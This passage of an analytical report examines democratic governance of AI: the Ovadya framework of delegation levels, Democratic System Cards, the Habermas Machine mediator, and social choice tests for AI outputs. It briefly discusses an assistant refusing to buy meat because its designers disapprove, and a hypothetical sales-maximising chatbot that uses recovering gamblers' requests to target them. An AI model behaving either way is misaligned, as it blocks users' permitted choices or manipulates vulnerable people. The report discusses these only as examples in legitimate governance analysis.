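Defenders of shareholders argue that executives shouldn't give power to anyone else, because companies do most good by maximising profit. This assumes that a company pays for the harm it causes, which usually takes effective government action. Ovadya and colleagues point out that even a company devoted to its shareholders needs trust, partly because customers and regulators demand it. Some large investors also own small stakes in almost everything, so they lose money when one of their companies harms the rest of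 the economy. Sharing some power can therefore be good business, but a company might still break a promise that became expensive. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, while Mowshowitz thinks it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. If Mowshowitz is right, a commitment should be made binding before keeping it becomes expensive.

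Accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible, object that democratic processes would slow it down and weaken democratic countries against their rivals. Ovadya and colleagues reply that these processes needn't be slow if people invest in better ones, and that using them demonstrates the values those countries want to defend. They also say good regulation may speed up innovation, but this is more a hope than a finding. Anthropic's delay weakens the simple form of the objection, since a leading lab judged six weeks of extra safety work worth the time. But Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A lab that waited for an assembly while its rivals carried on could lose its lead, so slow processes would work better if they applied to every lab at once.

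The technocratic objection is that AI is too complicated for people without expertise. Ovadya and colleagues accept that technical decisions about AI, like medical diagnoses, need trained people. But many decisions about AI, including which data to collect and what goals to give a model, also involve values. Citizens' assemblies have dealt with similarly difficult questions after hearing from experts. This reply works well when technical and moral questions can be separated. They can be only partly separated when setting a release threshold, because an assembly that asks for a risk below one in a million achieves little if no test can measure a risk that small.

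### Do the arguments for democracy succeed?

Even if all five replies are good, they show only that democratic control of AI is possible and sometimes useful. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) examine the positive case for it by comparing two ways to choose an AI's rules: letting the people it affects choose them, or letting moral experts do so. Since reasonable people disagree about right and wrong, and about whether there are right answers at all, nobody can simply prove that a set of rules is correct. Supporters of democracy hope to offer a political justification instead, that the rules are acceptable because the people subject to them had a say.

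One argument for democratic control is that it leads to better outcomes, because people may know what is good for them better than experts do, and experts may be biased. Steingrüber and Baum reply that supporters still have to show that people would be better off and that the public's choices wouldn't be biased. Supporters also have to account for cases where voters seem to have acted against their own interests.

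A more mathematical version uses Condorcet's jury theorem. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and voters judge independently, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the group grows. If each voter has a 60% chance of being right, a majority of 11 is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. If each has only a 40% chance, the majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time. Assembly members hear the same experts and influence one another, so they don't judge independently. Weaker versions of the theorem allow for some of this, but someone would have to show that they apply to the particular decision. The theorem could also support giving the decision to a panel of experts. And it assumes that there is a correct answer, so it fits poorly with an argument that starts by doubting there is one.

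The other argument is about coercion. If an AI assistant refuses to buy meat because its designers disapprove, they seem to be imposing their values on the user. Steingrüber and Baum find this more promising than the related complaint that designers gain illegitimate authority over users, since the assistant restricts people without giving them orders. The coercion argument still needs four premises:

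- Designers can coerce users through an AI's rules. This depends on the alternatives, because a user who can easily buy meat with another assistant is no more coerced than a customer at a vegan supermarket.
- Such coercion would be unjustified. Someone who is unsure about morality in general needs a reason to be confident about this, and there may be fair ways to choose rules under moral uncertainty without a vote.
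- A democratic process would justify the coercion. But its own rules, such as equal votes, rest on values that some people reject, and the only rules everyone accepts may be too weak to be useful.
- Experts couldn't avoid the problem by other means. They might avoid it by making sure that people can always choose between AI systems with different values.

Steingrüber and Baum present these as gaps to fill and don't claim that democratic control is unjustified. The last premise also looks stronger for some decisions than for others. Being able to choose between AI systems protects the person who wants to buy meat, but it doesn't protect a hospital patient whose records a criminal steals with somebody else's chatbot. Ovadya and colleagues' third-party condition therefore identifies the cases where that choice helps least.

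Steingrüber and Baum suspect that neither experts nor the public should decide alone, and they favour a mixture, with safeguards against AI monopolies. For instance, the public could list the considerations that matter, and experts could add missing ones or veto some. The democracy level of such a mixture would depend partly on whether experts working for the company could reject things for any reason or only on grounds fixed beforehand. Steingrüber and Baum leave the hard question of which parts of a decision need experts and which need the public to later research.

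### Use of the framework and activity that resembles it

The framework's creators have used the levels to rate Anthropic's experiment and Meta's two bodies. Use by a lab or government would be stronger evidence of uptake. Examples could include a completed Levels Decision Tool, a published target level for a named domain, or a contract requiring a provider to meet a target level.

The AI & Democracy Foundation's advisory work is weaker evidence that the framework is being used. The foundation offers to help AI companies run governance experiments and reduce the risks of using democratic processes. It also offers to advise governments and regulators on building capacity and making such processes permanent. These offers don't show that a client has used the framework. The foundation has supported pilots at Meta and OpenAI, but a company can run a pilot without choosing a level.

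A 2026 campaign for a Citizens' Track on AI seeks a place for citizens in the United Nations dialogue on AI governance. Its aim is close to the framework's, but that isn't evidence that the campaign uses the framework. If the track were created, it would rate L1 at most unless governments agreed in advance to adopt its proposals by default.

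## Checking whether a process is good enough for its power

A process at a high level has a lot of power, but it may still make bad decisions. A company can ignore bad advice from a panel (L1), but a bad binding decision (L3) affects users until it expires or another process replaces it. The more power a process has, the better it needs to be, and Ovadya and colleagues judge its quality separately from its level.

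Separate judgements also make it easier to see who is at fault. One company might hire an excellent provider and ignore the result, while another might promise to obey a badly run panel. Both could get the same overall score, although the first needs to act on the result and the second needs a better-run panel.

### The 13 dimensions

The framework sorts 13 dimensions of quality into three groups, according to who can improve them. The provider that runs the process is responsible for process quality. The company or government is responsible for delegation, meaning its capacity to hand over power and act on the result. Trust depends on everyone else, including the public, powerful interest groups and watchdogs.

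| Group | Dimension | What an assessor looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Process quality | Representation | Whether the people who propose and make the key decisions represent the constituent population |
| | Informedness | Whether decisions take account of critical information from experts, the authority, affected people and powerful groups |
| | Deliberation | Whether participants think decisions through, work together and have enough time |
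| | Substantiveness | Whether decisions deal with the real problem and are specific enough to carry out |
| | Robustness | Whether the process can withstand low turnout, manipulation and false claims of manipulation |
| | Legibility | Whether outsiders can find, understand and verify what happened and why |
| Delegation | Integration | Whether the authority gives the process the context it needs and builds the results into its own work |
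| | Ability to bind | Whether the authority has the technical and legal means to tie itself to the result |
| | Commitment | What the authority has promised, whether internally, privately or in public |
| Trust | Awareness | Whether the public knows that the system exists, how it works and how to get involved |
| | Participation | Whether people are willing and able to take part, receive fair pay and actually turn up |
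| | Accountability | Whether watchdogs have enough influence to hold the authority to its promises |
| | Buy-in | Whether the public and powerful groups accept the process and its decision as legitimate |

Commitment is easy to confuse with the ability to bind. A chief executive might sincerely promise to adopt an assembly's rules but have no legal way to stop a successor from dropping them. Another company might have a suitable contract ready but make no promise to adopt the rules.

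The 2024 version of the framework had only 12 dimensions. "Deliberation" was then the name of the whole first group, and it became a dimension of its own in 2025.

Failure in one group can damage the others. Ovadya and colleagues expect a backlash when a process has more power than its quality justifies, for example if someone subverts it or a decision that sounded good turns out to be counterproductive. Suppose advertisers secretly get their supporters onto a panel that sets binding rules on persuasion. When a journalist finds out, the public stops trusting the panel, and the company has an excuse to withdraw its promise. Fewer people then accept invitations to the next panel, so it is less representative.

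### Filling in a Democratic System Card

The Democratic System Card has three parts. The assessor first describes the system and anything it depends on, such as the population data behind the lottery. The assessor then describes how the system handles each dimension and uses the guiding questions to judge how well it does so. Finally, the assessor gives a verdict on the highest level the system can be trusted with for this decision in this context.

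Ovadya and colleagues illustrate the card with a hypothetical citizens' assembly for the UK government on the question "How should the UK address the risks of AI persuasion?" A lottery selects 100 people who roughly match the population on age, gender, geography, education and home ownership. They meet for six full days and four evenings, 60 hours in all. They hear from experts, interest groups and the government, then agree on recommendations. The government has promised to respond to the recommendations in public.

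The assembly does well on deliberation. Independent facilitators run both small groups and full sessions, and 60 hours is enough for the main issues, though some members would feel rushed. The assembly is also fairly well informed, partly because the government and interest groups comment on draft recommendations. But members differ in how easily they absorb large amounts of written or spoken material, and there is little time to forecast the effects of each option.

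Representation is harder to achieve. The organisers set the initial agenda, and 100 seats are too few to guarantee one for every small group. In a simple random draw of 100 people, a group that makes up 1% of the population has about a 37% chance of getting no seats (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). It has roughly the same chance of getting exactly one, and that person may then have to speak for the whole group. The chance of getting none falls to about 13% with 200 seats and about 5% with 300.

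Quotas solve this problem only for the traits the organisers choose. The UK assembly would be sure to include renters and homeowners, but it could easily have no member with a rare disability that makes people more vulnerable to a manipulative chatbot. Organisers can invite such people to give evidence, which helps the assembly understand them but doesn't give them a vote.

On delegation, the government promises to carry out, as far as possible, the recommendations it accepts in principle, but it largely decides for itself what is possible. On trust, few members of the public know about the assembly. An independent body reports on the government's progress but has limited power to compel action.

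The answers on this card show how to fill one in. They aren't evidence that such an assembly would work, although some read like reports of real events, such as the answer that the oversight body's public profile "commanded responsive actions where needed". On a card for a real assembly, an assessor should ask what the body demanded, when, and what the government then did.

### A verdict on the UK assembly

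Ovadya and colleagues don't say whether the process in their own example is good enough for its power, and the online *Democratic System Card Template* has no field for this verdict. Users should add it themselves.

The published paper and the online template also differ on whether the assembly's decisions could be made binding. According to the paper, Parliament could in theory make them binding, though this is outside the scope of the exercise. According to the template, the government has no legal way to bind MPs to a decision. Both can be true, because ministers and Parliament are different authorities. An Act of Parliament could give the assembly's rules legal force, but ministers can't guarantee that MPs will pass it, and a later Parliament could repeal it. Before answering whether the assembly could be made binding, an assessor should decide whether ministers or Parliament would be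 handing over power.

The card's answers lead to a verdict of L1, which is this report's and not Ovadya and colleagues' own. The quality of the discussion might justify L2, since a veto would give the government a chance to catch serious mistakes. But the recommendations couldn't take effect by default because policymakers would have to interpret them, and the government hasn't set its grounds for refusing them.

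Both problems are fixable. Legal drafters could help members turn their conclusions into complete rules, and the government could publish its grounds for a veto before the first meeting. L3 would be much harder to justify, because the public would have to obey rules from an assembly that most people had never heard of, and a small group with no member in the assembly could no longer hope for a government veto.

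This verdict depends on the weakest relevant dimensions rather than an average of all 13, because excellent facilitation can't make up for a missing legal power. But the card doesn't prescribe either method, and another assessor might reasonably answer L2, arguing that these members could write complete rules if asked.

### The Habermas Machine

Ovadya and colleagues also give a partial card for the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator from Google DeepMind that drafts statements a group might agree on. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, who include several of its designers, describe how it works:

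1. Each participant writes a short opinion, with reasons, on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements, for instance 32.
3. A second model uses each person's written opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes in a ranked-choice election, and shows the group the winner or the leading few.
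5. Participants criticise the chosen statement, and the system uses their criticisms to draft and select a revised one.

When the designers tested the system with parts removed, they found that the simulated election in steps 3 and 4 did the most to produce statements that people strongly endorsed.

The main trials, from 2024, involved more than 5,000 people in the UK and included a virtual citizens' assembly, according to the abstract reproduced by The Living Library. Groups had up to five members and spent about 15 minutes on each question. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reports that participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators in 56% of cases, modestly above the 50% that would mean no preference. Disagreement fell in groups that used the AI, but not in groups without a mediator. The first statements reflected majority and minority views roughly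 in proportion to their numbers, while the revised ones gave the minority extra weight. The model that predicted people's rankings was small and dated even by the standards of the time, so these results are a poor guide to what a current model could do.

The card is most favourable on deliberation, because people have to give reasons, respond to a text that includes other people's views, and see that text revised. It leaves representation and informedness to other systems. The machine works with whoever turns up and whatever they already know, so someone else has to select participants by lottery and give them evidence. The UK assembly could do both and then use the machine to help small groups draft their recommendations. The card covers only process quality, which is reasonable, because a tool has no level until some authority promises to do something with its output.

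The good assessment on deliberation can be challenged because participants never talk to one another. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's objection that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation. Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher the machine is named after, did not argue that discussion should be organised to end in agreement. If a group is split over whether a chatbot may flatter people, a statement everyone can endorse may omit the disagreement the company needs to know about.

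Tessler and colleagues warn that in large groups the method could produce short, bland statements, and that a summary of 1,000 opinions is hard to check. They suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then within clusters of ten tables, then among the ten clusters. People could then see at which stage their table's view had disappeared. This has not yet been tested in real decisions.

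*How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?*, by Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, describes a randomised trial in Finland in spring 2026, in which about 400 university students discussed the use of AI in higher education. The trial varies separately whether students use AI to learn about the subject, which the Habermas Machine leaves out, and whether AI combines their views. It doesn't test the Habermas Machine itself, but it should help show whether AI can improve informedness as well as drafting.

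### Are people too busy?

Some critics doubt that people would want to spend time governing AI, since people may see it as a job for companies and perhaps the government. Ovadya and colleagues reply that not everyone has to be interested all the time, and that the framework allows many kinds of process, some less demanding than others.

The reply is convincing about the total amount of time, but less so about who gives it. The UK assembly would take 6,000 hours from its members, about three and a half years of one person's full-time work, which is very little for a whole country. But sixty hours is a lot to ask of a single parent or a shift worker, even for generous pay, and quotas for age and education don't correct for how interested people are in AI. An assessor should find out who declined the invitation and why, because an average response rate can hide this kind of bias.

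*Habermolt* (2026) points out that although AI mediators speed up mediation, participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes AI representatives that would deliberate on people's behalf.

Such stand-ins could misrepresent the public. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) found that groups of simulated people ended in agreement more often than real groups did. A company that relied on a simulated panel might therefore announce a consensus on persuasion rules when real people disagree, and minority views would be the most likely to be lost. The error may differ in size or even direction for questions about values, so a company would have to compare its stand-ins with real people on the kind of question it wanted to settle.

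### Would two assessors agree?

In the 2024 paper, Ovadya and colleagues sketched graded scales for the three delegation dimensions. The scale for commitment closely follows the definitions of the levels, from no promise at L0 to a complete transfer of power at L5, so two people who read the same promise should usually agree on its level.

The 2024 paper promised similar scales for the other dimensions. The 2025 card has open questions instead, most of which begin "To what extent". It sets no thresholds, so an assessor can't look up how many members or hours of discussion a binding decision requires. This flexibility is reasonable because 60 hours might be excessive for rules on flattery and too little for a safety threshold, but it also lets a sympathetic assessor excuse almost any weakness.

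Ovadya and colleagues report no test of whether independent assessors reach the same verdict. Such tests are feasible. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), an evaluation of AI governance arrangements, notes that established programmes in comparative governance have shown what testing how reliably several people code the same material can achieve.

To test the card, researchers could have several assessors independently judge the records of 20 real processes, then compare their verdicts. The comparison would have to account for chance agreement. If two assessors each gave L1 to 80% of processes and L2 to the rest at random, they would still agree 68% of the time on average, so 70% agreement would be almost no evidence that the card produces consistent verdicts.

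Small differences in wording could also cause disagreement. In the blank form of the *Democratic System Card Template*, informedness means that decisions take critical information into account, but in its worked example, it means that the people deciding understand that information. An assembly that followed an expert's advice without understanding it might meet the first definition but not the second.

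The template is also designed for use with AI tools, and the paper suggests having a language model draft the card first. This saves time, but two assessors who start from the same AI draft will probably agree more often than they would without it. A test of the card should therefore require assessors to start from the evidence rather than an AI draft.

Outside standards could help. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls for investment in certification frameworks, third-party safety standards and the preservation of minority voices in AI-assisted democratic processes. The Living Library's *The Democratic Capabilities Gap Map* describes the AI & Democracy Foundation's follow-up to the cards, a map of the research and products still needed to improve each dimension of process quality. The map can help providers decide what to build, but assessors still need to agree on how good a process must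 be for L2 or L3.

### Tests from social choice theory

A more mathematical approach comes from Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of combining individual preferences into a collective decision. They treat an AI system as a kind of voting rule, which takes a user's prompt X and the stated preferences P₁ to Pₙ of n groups, and produces an answer Y:

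f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = Y

This allows them to apply tests designed for voting rules. One test, called participation (different from the card's dimension of that name), requires that no group gets a worse answer because it stated its preferences. Every group i must consider the system's answer with all the preferences at least as good as its answer without Pᵢ.

If recovering gamblers ask a chatbot not to pressure them into buying things, a system built to maximise sales might use the request to identify them as easy targets. In the participation test, a tester would run the same prompts with and without the request and check which answers the gamblers preferred. With 100 prompts and 20 groups, there would be 2,000 comparisons, and if a group did worse by speaking up in 60 of them, the violation rate would be 3%. The card could miss this problem because most of its questions concern how people made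 the rules and what the authority promised, whereas the test measures what the finished model does with people's wishes.

However, a chatbot that ignored everybody would pass this test, because nobody's request would make any difference. Testers should therefore add a second test, such as Pareto efficiency. A system fails that test if it could have given a different answer that every group liked at least as much and at least one group liked more. Testers can't check every possible answer, so they would have to use a sample. They would also need to judge which answer each group prefers, probably with a predictive model that could make the same kinds of mistake as the one in the Habermas Machine. Bachmann and colleagues have not yet tried these tests on real systems, and they note that the results would depend heavily on the choice of prompts.

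They also match known problems in social choice to stages of AI development, from authorising a use to adjusting a model after release. When people have to agree on a numerical threshold, for example, taking the median limits the influence of extreme or strategic votes. If five groups propose maximums of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 20 manipulative replies per 10,000, the average is 6.2 and the median is 3. If the last group raises its figure to 50, the average nearly doubles to 12.2 but the median stays at 3. An assessor could cite a rule like this as evidence that a process is robust.

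Choosing principles for a model resembles an election with several winners. Anthropic's 2023 experiment kept only the statements that had enough support in both opinion groups, so a principle that mattered a great deal to one group could lose. A proportional voting rule would guarantee that a large enough minority gets some of the principles it wants. That might be fairer to the minority, but it could give the model conflicting principles.

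None of these tests can detect whether people understood what they were voting for. Bachmann and colleagues expect that people will often need deliberative councils or similar bodies to help them form their preferences, and those bodies would need their own system cards.
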